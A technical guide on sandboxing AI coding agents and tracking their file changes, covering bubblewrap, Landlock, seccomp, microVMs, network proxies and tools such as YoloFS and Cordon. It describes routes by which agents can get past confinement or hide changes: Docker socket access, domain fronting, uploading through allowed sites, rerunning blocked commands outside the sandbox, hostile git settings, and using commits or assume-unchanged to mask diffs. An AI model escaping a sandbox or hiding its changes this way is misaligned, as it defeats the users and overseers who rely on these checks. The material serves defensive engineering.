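An allowlist that includes the test runner no longer limits what the agent can do, and the runner is the command that most needs confinement. In Codex, an allow rule for `pytest` would run it outside the sandbox, so it is safer to leave it off that list and let it run inside. Tests can still run under confinement. Wang and Zheng ran `pytest`, `make`, `node` and `python3` unmodified in Sandlock after giving each tool access to the temporary directories it needed.

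A practical arrangement is to give the agent search and read commands, a file tool for edits, and a separate tool that runs `pytest` with an argument list the harness controls. These tools can run without the user's approval, as long as the operating system blocks the test process from accessing the original repository, the rest of the home directory and the network. If some tests need the network, the harness can ask the user once, before the session starts, which addresses to allow.

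## Confining what commands can reach

Commands run from a shell started in the working copy can still reach files outside it. The current directory only determines where relative paths start. `rm -rf src` deletes the copy's source files, but `rm -rf /home/ana/project/src` deletes the original's, and `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519` prints the user's private key. An agent can use such a path without bad intent, because full paths appear in error messages, configuration files and the user's own request.

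The operating system has to limit what a command can reach, because the command's child processes can make any file or network request that the command can.

### A separate view of the files

On Linux, a small program called bubblewrap (`bwrap`) starts a command in its own mount namespace, so the harness can choose which directories the command finds and at which paths. If the working copy is in `/work/task-1`, the harness could run the example repository's tests like this:

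```
bwrap --ro-bind / / \
      --tmpfs /home/ana --tmpfs /work --tmpfs /run --tmpfs /tmp \
      --bind /work/task-1 /home/ana/project \
      --dev /dev --proc /proc --unshare-pid --unshare-net \
      --die-with-parent --chdir /home/ana/project \
      pytest
```

The first option makes the machine's whole filesystem visible but read-only. The next four put empty in-memory directories over the home directory, the other agents' working copies, the system's sockets and the temporary files. `--bind` then places the working copy at the original's usual path. Absolute paths in the project's files therefore lead to the copy, and the original has no path inside the sandbox. The remaining options hide outside processes, block network access, and kill the command if the harness exits.

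The symbolic link that points outside the example repository is now broken if its target is in the home directory, and leads to read-only files if the target is elsewhere.

*Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, a third-party guide, shows a simplified version of the command that Codex builds. The command also makes the machine read-only except for one directory, but that directory is the live project, with `.git` kept read-only.

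bubblewrap needs permission to create namespaces without root, which Ubuntu has restricted since version 23.10. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for a code editor with a built-in agent, Ubuntu 25.04 and later include a profile that lifts the restriction for bubblewrap. On older versions, an administrator has to install it. Zed refuses to use a `bwrap` that runs as root, because some of its arguments depend on what the model wrote.

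### Rules on files and system calls

Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, lets a process without root privileges restrict itself and everything it later starts. Its rules grant rights, such as reading or writing, over whole directory trees, and the kernel refuses any access of those kinds that no rule grants. The kernel follows a symbolic link before it applies the rules, so a link in the working copy doesn't extend the agent's rights.

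Landlock can block access to a path, but it can't redirect the path to another location. If a file in the working copy contains a path into the original repository, a program that uses that path gets a permission error instead of reaching the copy. A harness that relies on Landlock alone therefore has to change such paths to point to the copy before running commands.

A process can tighten its Landlock rules but never loosen them. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) describes an open-source sandbox, nono, whose limits therefore last for the life of the process. Newer kernels also let Landlock restrict TCP ports and some communication between processes. According to Wang and Zheng, Landlock doesn't cover UDP, a simpler network protocol that carries most name lookups. Sandlock checks the kernel's Landlock version at startup and refuses to run if that version is too old, since silently applying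 weaker rules would be worse than an error.

seccomp filters system calls. It can block a call such as `mount` completely, but a plain filter has only the call's number and numeric arguments to go on. A file path is text in the program's memory, so seccomp alone can't distinguish the original from the working copy. Sandlock leaves files to Landlock and uses seccomp mainly for calls that Landlock has no rule for.

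The macOS counterpart is Seatbelt, which the harness uses by passing a text profile to the `sandbox-exec` command. The sample profile in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* denies everything by default but allows reading any file and writing inside the project, except in `.git`. Like Landlock, Seatbelt can refuse access to a path but can't make the working copy appear at that path. Zed also restricts which macOS system services a command can contact, because some of them can start programs outside the sandbox or read the clipboard.

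Support on Windows is weaker. Zed and Claude Code can confine commands only inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux virtual machine. On native Windows, Claude Code runs them unsandboxed. According to the same third-party guide, Codex runs them under a separate Windows account with few rights.

### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

A container combines namespaces and seccomp with an image, a directory tree that holds a small Linux system. Commands in the container have access to the image's files instead of the user's, plus any directories the user mounts. But Sekaran and Selajev explain in *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers* that containers share the host's kernel. A program that exploits a bug in that kernel can escape the container.

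gVisor, which Google develops, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. It is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself, so hostile code has less of the host's kernel to attack. In exchange, gVisor's own code becomes critical, as Pillar Security notes in its comparison of sandbox types. Wang and Zheng add that build tools can run slower under gVisor or fail because of subtle differences from Linux.

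A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel. Hostile code that takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. Docker uses microVMs for its agent sandboxes and gives the agent administrator rights inside them, because the protection doesn't depend on restricting the agent there. Each sandbox also has its own Docker Engine, so the agent can build and run containers without controlling the user's engine.

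A stronger boundary doesn't protect anything the user passes through it. If the user mounts the live project with write access, an `rm -rf` inside the virtual machine deletes the real files. An agent in a microVM can also leak any key it holds there.

### Start-up time and trust

Wang and Zheng timed `/bin/echo`, a program that does almost nothing, on a laptop-class machine. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock. Their paper also lists approximate start-up times for other tools, but it describes experiments only with Sandlock and Docker.

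| Mechanism | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms |
| bubblewrap or firejail | 30 ms |
| Firecracker (microVM) | 100 ms |
| gVisor | 200 ms |
| Docker without root | 300 ms |

If an agent runs 200 commands, starting Sandlock for each one adds about a second in total, while starting a new Docker container for each adds about 50 seconds. The harness can avoid most of that delay by using one container per session for all commands, but processes and temporary files from one command then remain for the next. Start-up time is a poor reason to reject a microVM that starts once per session, because a single model response usually takes longer than any start-up time in the table.

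Running speed can differ too. In the same tests, the Redis database ran at full speed under Sandlock and at about 76% of full speed in Docker. A database benchmark uses the network more than the file system, so these results are weak evidence of how fast a build would run.

Sandlock is fast, but Wang and Zheng assume that the host's kernel, Sandlock's supervisor and the harness can be trusted. Their threat model excludes kernel vulnerabilities, attackers who already have administrator rights, side channels (leaks through effects such as timing), and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. They recommend a microVM for hostile programs from several users on one machine. A process sandbox is a reasonable choice against a careless model or an ordinary malicious package on a developer's own machine, but a poor one for running code suspected of containing a kernel exploit.

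### Secrets in files and environment variables

If a command reads a secret, discarding the working copy doesn't undo that, so the sandbox should hide the home directory by default and expose only listed exceptions. These usually include language runtimes and compilers installed there, which the harness can mount read-only. Hiding only a list of forbidden files fails whenever a program stores a token somewhere the designer didn't think of.

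Claude Code's sandbox leaves most of the machine readable, including the file that holds Amazon cloud credentials, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an earlier version of that documentation, shows how to deny reads of the home directory (`~/`) but allow reads of the project (`.`). The dot means the project only if the rule is in the project's settings. In the user's settings it means `~/.claude`, so the project stays blocked.

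Hiding `.env` doesn't protect a key that is also in an environment variable. Programs inherit these variables from the program that starts them, and developers often load `.env` into the terminal where they launch the agent. Any command can then print the key with `env`. Claude Code passes its whole environment to sandboxed commands unless the user changes a setting. A harness should instead start from an empty environment and add only the variables the tests need, such as `PATH`, `HOME` and the language setting.

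### Network limits

An agent fixing a test may not need the network if the repository's dependencies are already installed. In that case, blocking all network access is the simplest safe choice. If the agent has to install packages, the harness can use a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards connections only to allowed domains.

The proxy can only restrict commands that connect through it. Environment variables can configure a program to use the proxy, but the program can ignore them, so the sandbox must also block direct network connections. Claude Code does both, and its list of allowed domains is initially empty.

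Name lookups must be restricted too, because a program can send data to an attacker by encoding it in the names it looks up. Docker's sandboxes use an internal resolver that enforces the network policy, and they block UDP by default. Sandlock looks up each allowed name once at the start and keeps the address, so an attacker can't redirect the program later by pointing an allowed name at a different machine. This also means Sandlock can't accept wildcards such as `*.npmjs.org`.

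Domain lists have other limits:

- Programs that don't use HTTP, such as SSH, may fail behind the proxy. Zed recommends HTTPS addresses for git.
- The proxy in Claude Code decides from the host name that the program supplies and, in Anthropic's earlier documentation, does not decrypt the traffic. Some hosting networks accept a connection that names one site and then deliver the encrypted request to another. This trick is known as domain fronting.
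- An allowed site may accept uploads. Code that can download from `github.com` can also send files to an attacker's repository there, using a token that the attacker supplies.

The Cowork leak described earlier, in which an agent uploaded files to an attacker's Anthropic account, was an example of the last problem. Anthropic fixed it with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token, so the attacker's key no longer works. Anthropic now advises treating each allowed domain as permission to use every function available there.

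A proxy that decrypts traffic can apply narrower rules. Sandlock can filter by HTTP method and path, so it could let the agent download a package from a registry but not publish one. Filtering HTTPS this way works only for programs that accept a certificate supplied by the sandbox, and some reject it.

### Lending a credential without revealing it

The tests in the example call a paid service with the key in `.env`. They would fail if the sandbox held a dummy key, but the agent could leak the real one. A proxy can solve this by holding the real key outside the sandbox and adding it only to requests to that service.

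Docker's proxy replaces the keys that agents use to reach their model providers. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototype sandboxes that confine an agent's commands to chosen folders and hosts. Willison notes that they can replace credentials in a similar way. microsandbox, an open-source microVM tool, replaces a placeholder with the real key.

With this arrangement the agent can't reveal the key but can still use it. A test could delete the user's data at the paid service as easily as before, so the user should create a separate key with few permissions, preferably for a test account.

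By default, Docker's sandboxes forward requests to the user's SSH agent, a program that keeps private keys and signs with them on request. The keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can request a signature. If the network policy permits the connection, a malicious package could log in to the user's servers or push to their repositories. Users who don't need git over SSH can avoid this risk by turning forwarding off.

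To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to read private data, be exposed to the attacker's instructions, and have a way to send data out. Wang and Zheng propose that the harness split a task into a series of processes with different limits, so that none has all three. For example, one process could read a private file without network access and pass its output to the next through a pipe. A hijacked process can still put misleading text into the pipe.

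### Sockets to host services

A command can also get around the sandbox by sending a request to a program outside it. Many programs on Linux and macOS accept requests through Unix sockets, which look like files. Docker's socket is `/var/run/docker.sock`. A command that can connect to it can start a container with the user's entire disk mounted, and that container runs outside the sandbox.

Making the disk read-only doesn't prevent this, because connecting to a socket doesn't change the file system. Commands can also still connect to sockets that have a path after `--unshare-net` removes the network. The `bwrap` command above puts an empty directory over `/run`, where most of these sockets are. Zed blocks all Unix sockets for sandboxed commands, and Claude Code's sandbox on WSL2 blocks the socket that Linux commands use to start Windows programs.

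Small channels between the sandbox and the host can remain even when the sandbox is a virtual machine. Processes in Docker's local sandboxes can put text on the user's clipboard, and Docker advises users to check the clipboard before pasting if they have run untrusted code.

### Asking when a command first touches a path

All of these rules require someone to predict what the agent will need. bubblewrap and Docker set up the agent's view of the disk at launch, and a process under Landlock can't regain access it has given up. If a build needs an unexpected file, the command fails, and the user has to change the rules and start it again.

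Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS to ask during the command. Each path has one of five policies:

| Policy | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| `allow` | allowed | allowed |
| `write-ask` | allowed | user decides |
| `read-only` | allowed | refused |
| `ask` | user decides | user decides |
| `deny` | refused | refused |

A path without its own policy inherits the policy of the nearest directory above it. For the example repository, the user could set `allow` on the project, `deny` on `.env` and `ask` on the home directory. If a dependency's build script then tries to read the user's SSH key, YoloFS pauses the thread that made the request and shows the user the path, operation and process name. The user can allow or refuse access, and can save the answer as a rule for the file. The command then continues with the file or gets an error. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses access.

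The user can change the rules at any time, and each change applies from the next access. The agent can't change the rules because the kernel rejects rule changes and approvals from any process whose root directory is the YoloFS mount.

"Read `~/.ssh/id_rsa`?" is easier to judge than `cargo build`, and the answer covers every program that might open the file.

The researchers compared the number of prompts on 112 small tasks, such as copying a file or searching a directory, inside and outside the project:

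| Setup | Tasks completed | Prompts per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

Codex needed more tool calls because its commands often failed in the sandbox and it reran them outside. A script answered every prompt with "allow", so the experiment measures how often each setup interrupts the user, not how well people would answer. A long build that touches many unfamiliar directories could still cause prompt fatigue. YoloFS also lets commands list directories without a prompt, so the names of private files remain visible.

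### Memory, disk, processes and time

A runaway test can make the machine unusable without touching a forbidden file. Linux can limit a whole group of processes with control groups (cgroups), and on most current distributions an ordinary user can create one through systemd:

```
systemd-run --user --scope -p MemoryMax=1500M \
            -p MemorySwapMax=0 -p TasksMax=200 bwrap ...
```

With four agents on the 8 GB laptop from the earlier example, this limit leaves at least 2 GB for everything else. Files that an agent's commands write to a tmpfs count toward the same limit. When a group exceeds it, the kernel kills a process, and the test run may end without a useful message. As with a full tmpfs, the harness should tell the agent which limit it hit.

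The older `ulimit` settings are weaker because most apply to each process separately. A program can get around a 1 GB memory limit by starting ten processes.

Sandlock's supervisor limits resource use without cgroups. It adds up the address space a program requests and ends the program if the total exceeds a limit. It also refuses to create processes beyond a set number, and slows a program by repeatedly pausing it. Some language runtimes reserve far more address space than they use, so a low memory limit might stop a harmless program. Wang and Zheng consider Sandlock's limits sufficient for buggy code and recommend cgroups against deliberate attacks.

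Disk use needs a separate limit. If the working copy is not in a tmpfs or BranchFS, an administrator can set an ext4, XFS or btrfs quota on its directory or subvolume.

The harness can stop a command after a set time, but it has to stop every process the command started, because killing only the shell can leave a test server running in the background. `--unshare-pid` puts the processes in a separate PID namespace, and the kernel kills all of them when the namespace's first process ends. The time limit should depend on the job, since two minutes may be enough for a test but not for a large build.

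### Current products

Most coding agents come with some of these limits, but their commands usually still run in the live project rather than a copy. The table shows how commands run once the sandbox is on.

| Product | Where commands write | What they can read | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Live project | Most of the machine | Through a proxy, with no domains allowed at first |
| Codex | Live project | Most of the machine | Off |
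| Zed | Live project, except git data | Most of the machine | Off until the user approves |
| Docker Sandboxes | Live project, or a private clone | The virtual machine and mounted directories | Through a proxy, with some domains allowed at first |

OpenAI says Codex's sandbox is usually limited to the current workspace, with network access off by default. The entry on what Codex can read comes from the third-party guide. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user enables it. Of the six harnesses Zhong and colleagues examined, two (Codex and Cursor) had a sandbox on by default, three offered one as an option, and OpenCode had none.

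Only Docker offers a copy, and users must request it with `--clone`. By default, `sbx run` gives the agent write access to the current directory, and Docker says there is no boundary between the agent's edits and the user's files. A third mode mounts no project, and the agent works on files inside the virtual machine.

An agent that can write to the live project can also escape the sandbox indirectly. Zed warns that an agent could add a Rust macro that the editor's code analyzer then runs outside the sandbox. The agent could also create a submodule with hostile git settings, which some shell prompts would trigger the next time they check the repository's status. A separate working copy avoids this only if the user doesn't open it in an editor or run git there outside the sandbox.

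A user of Claude Code or Codex can get a copy-on-write sandbox with fairly little effort by making a reflink copy of the repository and starting the agent there with its sandbox on. Shell commands can then write to the copy but not to the original, which the sandbox treats as outside the project. They can still read the original, including its `.env`, unless the user blocks access. In Codex and Zed, the agent also can't commit in the copy by default, because both keep git data read-only to protect what is normally the user's real history.

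Some tools add a sandbox to any agent. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), written for Kudelski Security, compares four: nono, Docker Sandboxes, microsandbox and OpenShell. nono and OpenShell take one of the two main approaches, restricting processes with rules in the kernel. According to NVIDIA, which makes OpenShell, it uses Landlock for files, seccomp for system calls and a network that blocks every undeclared connection. Docker Sandboxes and microsandbox take the other approach, giving each sandbox a separate kernel. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reports that none of four sandboxes, including nono and Claude Code's, stopped all six kinds of attack in a September 2026 test.

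### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic confines commands differently in each of three products. On claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on the company's servers, and files last for one session. Claude Code uses bubblewrap or Seatbelt on the user's machine, and the company says this reduced permission prompts by 84%. Cowork, whose users often can't judge a shell command, uses a full virtual machine.

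The first version of Anthropic's Cowork ran both the harness and the agent's commands inside a virtual machine. No program outside the machine could grant the agent an exception, but Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the harness out and kept the commands inside, and says this had little effect on security. The virtual machine also hid the agent from the monitoring software that companies install on employees' computers, and Cowork now exports logs for administrators to inspect afterwards.

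In these products, the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp worked, but the network proxy that Anthropic wrote itself failed. A team that builds its own harness should expect its own code to be the weaker part too, and spend most of its review time on its proxy, path checks and launch code.

### Giving every tool the same files

Claude Code's sandbox rules don't apply to its file tools, so blocking a file for shell commands doesn't stop the Read tool from opening it. In a copy-on-write design, the file tools have to use the same working copy as the shell, or the agent edits the original and tests the copy.

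Placing the working copy at the original's path makes that mistake easier to make. Suppose the model outputs a call to edit `/home/ana/project/src/app.py`. A shell command in the sandbox would open the working copy, but a file tool running outside the sandbox would use the same path and change the original.

Translating the path in the harness fixes the ordinary case, but a symbolic link in the working copy could still lead the file tool to a real file. It is safer to run a small helper program inside the sandbox and have the harness send it every read, edit and search. The helper can access only the files the shell can, and has the same limits.

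Running the entire harness inside the sandbox also gives all its tools the same files. But the harness needs to contact the model's provider, so the sandbox must allow that connection and either hold the provider's key or use a proxy that adds it. Willison's prototypes avoid this by keeping the agent outside and sending only its commands into the sandbox. In either design, where to run MCP servers is a separate decision, since Docker, for example, can run local ones on the host.

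### When the sandbox blocks a command

Sandboxes sometimes block legitimate work, so many harnesses offer to rerun the blocked command outside the sandbox. Claude Code can ask the user for permission to do this, and Codex asks when it needs to go beyond its sandbox. This lets the agent use tools that can't run inside the sandbox. Anthropic's earlier documentation lists `docker` and the file watcher `watchman` as examples.

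When an agent asks to run a blocked command outside the sandbox, the decision returns to a tired user with little information. Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as a linter or a build, secretly deleted or overwrote files. Codex's sandbox blocked the command in each task, and Codex then asked to run it outside. The request showed the command but not the damage it would do, so a user who clicked "yes" would have lost the files. Injected instructions can also exploit this fallback. Anthropic points out that a persuasive prompt or a careless click can get the program outside the sandbox to run a command without limits.

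Falling back to running a command outside the sandbox is worse in a copy-on-write design, because the command can then run without the protection of the copy as well as without the limits. If a mount namespace places the working copy at the original repository's path, the same command run outside that namespace acts on the original.

The harness should therefore offer to relax one limit and rerun the command inside the sandbox. Zed can grant access to a single host or directory for one action, for the current conversation, or permanently, and it requires the agent to give a reason. It also offers to run the command outside the sandbox, but a harness with a working copy should leave that option out. If a task needs Docker, a microVM with its own Docker Engine is better than giving the agent access to the user's.

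A sandbox can fail to start, for example because bubblewrap is missing. Zed may then show a warning and run the command unsandboxed, and Anthropic's earlier documentation describes the same default for Claude Code. Claude Code's `failIfUnavailable` setting turns the warning into an error, and `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` prevents it from retrying commands outside the sandbox. A harness meant to leave the original repository unchanged should block unsandboxed commands by default.

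## Recording which files changed

Confinement keeps a command's writes inside the working copy, but the harness still has to find out which of the copy's 21,000 files changed. It can compare the files before and after each command or get a list of changed files from the layer that handled the writes.

### A manifest of the working copy

A manifest lists every path in the working copy with enough detail to reveal a change. The harness makes one before the agent's first command and another after each command, then compares the latest two:

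```
scan(root, old):
    new.start = current time
    for each path under root, without following links:
        s = lstat(path)
        entry = type, mode, size, mtime and ctime from s
        if s is a symbolic link:
            entry.hash = hash(link target)
        else if s is a regular file:
            if old[path] has the same type, size, mtime and ctime
               and s.mtime < old.start - 2 seconds:
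                entry.hash = old[path].hash
            else:
                entry.hash = hash(file contents)
        new[path] = entry
    return new

compare(old, new):
    for each path in old or new:
        if path is not in old:         report "created"
        else if path is not in new:    report "deleted"
        else:
            if type or hash differs:   report "modified"
            if mode differs:           report "permission-changed"
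```

The `lstat` call returns a path's metadata without following a symbolic link. The mode holds the permissions, mtime is when the contents last changed, and ctime is when the contents or the metadata last changed. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and files with different contents practically never have the same hash.

The scanner checks each file's type before opening it, because opening a named pipe can block until another program writes to it. The harness should keep the manifest outside the working copy so that the agent can't edit it.

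Suppose one command in the example repository runs a script that fixes `src/app.py`, deletes `src/old.py`, renames `src/util.py` to `src/helpers.py`, makes `run_tests.sh` executable and then runs the tests. The two manifests differ as follows, with hashes shortened to two characters:

| Path | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `src/app.py` | mode 644, hash `a1` | mode 644, hash `b7` | modified |
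| `src/old.py` | mode 644, hash `d4` | missing | deleted |
| `src/util.py` | mode 644, hash `c3` | missing | deleted |
| `src/helpers.py` | missing | mode 644, hash `c3` | created |
| `run_tests.sh` | mode 644, hash `e9` | mode 755, hash `e9` | permission-changed |
| `.pytest_cache/` and its files | missing | present | created |

### What a scan costs

Hashing every file after every command would be slow. *Aegis OS* reports that an early version took 542 ms on btrfs to read 1,000 files three times each (in the original, the agent's copy and a saved baseline), or about 180 ms per pass. At that rate, one pass over the example's 480 MB would take about 1.1 seconds if the time depends on the amount of data, or about 3.8 seconds if it depends on the number of files. Over 200 commands, that adds 4 to 13 minutes, plus the time to compute the hashes.

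The same status query dropped to 7 ms when it compared metadata and read only the files whose metadata differed. At that rate, checking the example repository would take about 150 ms per command, or half a minute over 200 commands.

The shortcut works only if the copying tool preserves modification times. Otherwise, every file in the copy looks new. Inode numbers (a file system's internal file identifiers) and ctimes always change in a copy, so the harness should make the first manifest from the finished copy, not the original. Git also compares both, so the first `git status` in a fresh copy must reread the tracked files.

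### Edits that metadata can miss

Linux has traditionally stamped files with a clock that advances once per jiffy, a kernel tick of 1 to 10 milliseconds. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Multigrain Timestamps*, all changes to a file within one jiffy get the same time. Suppose a script writes `timeout = 10` to a file, the harness records the file in its manifest, and a leftover process changes the line to `timeout = 90` within the same jiffy. The file's size and times would match the manifest, so a check of metadata alone would miss the change.

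Git has the same problem with its index, the file that records the metadata of tracked files. The window in which a change can be missed is longer in Git, because on Linux it ignores fractions of a second by default. Git's documentation calls an entry "racily clean" if it looks unchanged but may not be. Git therefore compares the contents whenever a file's mtime is the same as or later than the index's.

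That check would stop working if Git later updated the index for another file, because the index would then look newer than the missed edit. So when Git rewrites an index that contains racily clean entries, it sets their recorded size to zero, which forces a check next time. Checking many such entries is slow. On an old desktop processor, comparing the Linux source tree took 2.22 seconds when all of its more than 20,000 entries were racily clean, and 0.14 seconds once Git had checked them.

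The pseudocode uses the wider margin from Aegis OS, which treats a file with matching metadata as unchanged only if its mtime is more than two seconds older than the clone, and reads newer files in full. In practice, the harness rereads little beyond the files the last command wrote, unless someone installed the dependencies just before the session.

Newer kernels can narrow the gap with multigrain timestamps. After a program reads a file's timestamps, the kernel gives the next change a different one. The harness could therefore detect edits made after a scan, provided that the file system supports the feature and the harness compares the full timestamp.

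A program can also rewrite a file without changing its size and then restore its earlier mtime. Tools that unpack archives routinely restore old mtimes, so this can happen without malicious intent. *Aegis OS* acknowledges that its check misses such edits because it compares only size and mtime.

Aegis OS uses the same comparison to list changes for review and to decide what to write back, so an edit that the comparison misses stays in the working copy. The user may still get a fix that passed its tests only because of that edit. The same error would be dangerous in a harness that replaced the whole original directory with the copy, because the missed edit would reach the original without review.

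Recording ctime catches most edits that mtime misses, because ordinary programs can't set ctime. Changing mtime, even to restore an earlier value, updates ctime. Running `chmod` also updates it, so the harness does one unnecessary read. The harness can also hash every file once before the final review, when a few seconds' delay hardly matters.

### Using `git status`

`git status` needs no extra code, but it misses some changes. By default it leaves out ignored files and shows a new directory as a single entry. The `--ignored` and `--untracked-files=all` options list those files too, but no option covers files outside the repository. Git compares only the executable bit of a file's permissions, so if a command makes a private file readable by every user on the machine, `git status` doesn't report it.

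*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back an agent's changes until it has checked them, and measures how many changes fall outside the files Git tracks. Across 15 trials of five scripted failures, a median of 73 differences in the file system remained after `git restore` or `git reset`. Adding `git clean`, which deletes untracked files, brought the median to zero, but recovery still failed in 3 of the 15 trials because file permissions had changed.

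The agent can also change what `git status` shows. If it commits its work, `git status` compares the files with the new commit and lists no changes. The harness can avoid this by recording the starting commit outside the working copy and comparing the files with that commit. An agent can also mark a file with `git update-index --assume-unchanged`, which makes Git assume that the file matches the index. Git's settings can name a program for `git status` to run, so a harness should run `git status` inside the sandbox.

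Git is a convenient way to show users source changes, but it isn't reliable enough to be the only record of what an agent did.

### Reading an overlay's upper directory

An overlay's upper directory contains every change to the mounted tree, so the harness has to examine only the files there. After the small edit, delete and rename in the example, the directory holds about 160 KB of data and two whiteouts, plus whatever the tests wrote.

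The upper directory can also contain files that didn't change. OverlayFS copies a file up when a program opens it for writing, and Brown notes that the program may then write nothing. The harness therefore has to compare each file there with the original. The copy keeps the original's mtime, so a matching size and mtime usually mean the file is unchanged, with the same exceptions as before.

To find every deletion, the harness has to check for opaque directories as well as whiteouts. If a command deletes `node_modules` and creates it again, OverlayFS marks the new directory as opaque and stores no whiteouts for its old contents. The harness then has to list the original directory and report every file that has no replacement in the new one.

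The upper directory holds only the latest state of the changed files. A file that one command created and the next deleted leaves no trace, and nothing shows which command made a change. The harness can recover what each command changed by scanning the upper directory after every command and comparing it with a manifest from the previous scan. Each scan covers a few dozen files instead of 21,000.

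### The YoloFS journal

YoloFS records changes as they happen. Whenever a system call changes which file a path leads to, the kernel adds a record to a journal that the agent's commands can't reach. Zhong and colleagues show the records for the six example calls from earlier:

| System call | Journal record | What was there before |
|---|---|---|
| Open `a/x` and empty it | `a/x` is now stored file 1 | the original `a/x` |
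| Write new text to `a/x` | none | |
| Delete `a/y` | `a/y` deleted | the original `a/y` |
| Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | `a/x` renamed to `a/y` | stored file 1 at `a/x`, nothing at `a/y` |
| Create the directory `c` | `c` is now stored item 2 | nothing |
| Rename `a` to `c/b` | `a` renamed to `c/b` | the original `a`, nothing at `c/b` |

A separate program replays these records to work out the net effect.

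The last column lets YoloFS report on one command without replaying the whole session. YoloFS adds a marker to the journal after each command. For each path, the first record after the previous marker gives the old state, and replaying the command's remaining records gives the new one. The old state also distinguishes new files from edited ones, which produce the same kind of record, because a new file had nothing at its path before.

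The journal also records accesses that YoloFS blocked or prompted the user about, and changes to the access rules. None of the other methods records attempted reads. But YoloFS doesn't log reads that a rule already allows, so if the user sets `allow` on the whole project, an agent can read `.env` without leaving an entry.

### Cordon's scan of a copied directory

For each command, Cordon copies the real working tree into a fresh temporary directory, adds the files that the task has already changed, and runs the command there in a sandbox. It then uses a manifest to list the created, modified, permission-changed and deleted paths.

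Cordon then turns the list into staged writes, which are changes it has stored but not yet applied. For each turn, it saves the changed files and a JSON manifest that maps each path in the real workspace to a saved file or a deletion marker. Replaying the manifests in order gives the next command the current state.

This lets Cordon check a command's effects against rules before they reach the user's files. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted directory but deleted a large number of files. A command filter or a sandbox would have allowed it. Cordon counted the staged deletions and discarded them because they exceeded its limit.

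The method is portable, but the time to start a command grows with the size of the workspace. To save time, Cordon's snapshots skip `.git`, `node_modules` and Python's compiled files. If a command patched an installed dependency, the patch would therefore be missing from the list and would probably be gone when the next command started. A harness for the example repository, where most files are dependencies, would need a different exclusion list.

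### Renames

Most of these methods don't record a rename as such. The file `src/util.py`, renamed to `src/helpers.py`, appears in each as follows:

| Method | Entries |
|---|---|
| Manifest | one deleted path and one created path with the same hash |
| `git status` | a deleted file and an untracked one |
| Upper directory | a whiteout and a full copy |
| YoloFS journal | one rename |
| Cordon | a deletion marker and a saved file |

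If a renamed 80 KB file appears only as a deletion and a new file, a reviewer has to read all of it again. The harness can pair deleted and created paths that have equal hashes, but this fails if the agent also edited the file, and it is ambiguous for identical files, such as Python's empty `__init__.py` files. Once the agent stages the rename, Git can also match files that are similar but not identical and report their similarity as a percentage. Either kind of match is a guess, so the report should keep both paths. If the agent renames a directory of 20,000 files, a manifest lists 40,000 changes, while YoloFS lists one.

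### Build output and late writes

A test run can create so many files that a one-file fix is hard to find in the list of changes. Python saves a compiled version of each module it imports, so the first run in the example could add hundreds of files to the list. The best remedy is to send this output elsewhere. Aegis OS gives each agent a private directory for compiler output, which is also preserved when the agent rolls back its edits. For Python, setting the `PYTHONPYCACHEPREFIX` variable moves the compiled files to another directory.

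The harness should group the remaining output by directory and show a count. It shouldn't hide everything that `.gitignore` covers, since the agent can edit that file, and a hostile script could change an ignored dependency that the next test run will execute.

A command can also leave a process running that writes to files after the scan. The manifest then lists those changes under the next command, as does the YoloFS journal, which records them after the marker. If the process writes after the last scan, the user may accept a different version of a file from the one they reviewed. The harness should stop all of a command's processes before it scans. If a development server has to stay up between commands, the harness can stop it before the final scan.

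### Links and permissions

Scanners often mishandle symbolic links. Suppose a command replaces `config.json` with a link to an identical file outside the working copy. A scanner that follows links finds the same contents and reports no change, but later writes to `config.json` will go to the outside file. A scanner can detect the replacement by recording whether each path is a file or a link, and where each link points.

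Permission changes need their own entry because they don't alter a file's contents. After a `chmod`, an overlay's upper directory contains a copy of the file with the same contents, which a harness that compares only contents would discard as unchanged. The manifest above leaves out access-control lists and extended attributes, which can grant access or privileges on Linux. A harness should record them if it will write them back.

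### Reporting to the agent

After each command, the agent needs a short list of net changes, with deletions and other surprises near the top. For the example, the harness could add this to the command's output:

```
deleted    src/old.py
renamed    src/util.py -> src/helpers.py
modified   src/app.py (+4 -1 lines)
mode       run_tests.sh 644 -> 755
created    5 files in .pytest_cache
```

Zhong and colleagues tested whether such reports help, using their 11 tasks with secretly destructive commands. With YoloFS, Claude Code received a summary of file changes after each command and could return to an earlier state. It noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks, though nobody had told it to look for any. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in 10 tasks, and in the other it inspected the program and asked the user first.

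In one successful run, a code formatter rewrote two source files and deleted two documents. The agent saw the list of changed files, investigated, rolled back the changes and then read the script. In the three failed runs, the changes seemed to suit the task. For example, an installer overwrote `config.json` and `.env` with production defaults, and the agent judged the result "safe and expected".

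These results probably overstate the benefit for a real project. The test projects had 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. The agent also received the report and the undo function together, so the effect of the report alone is unknown.

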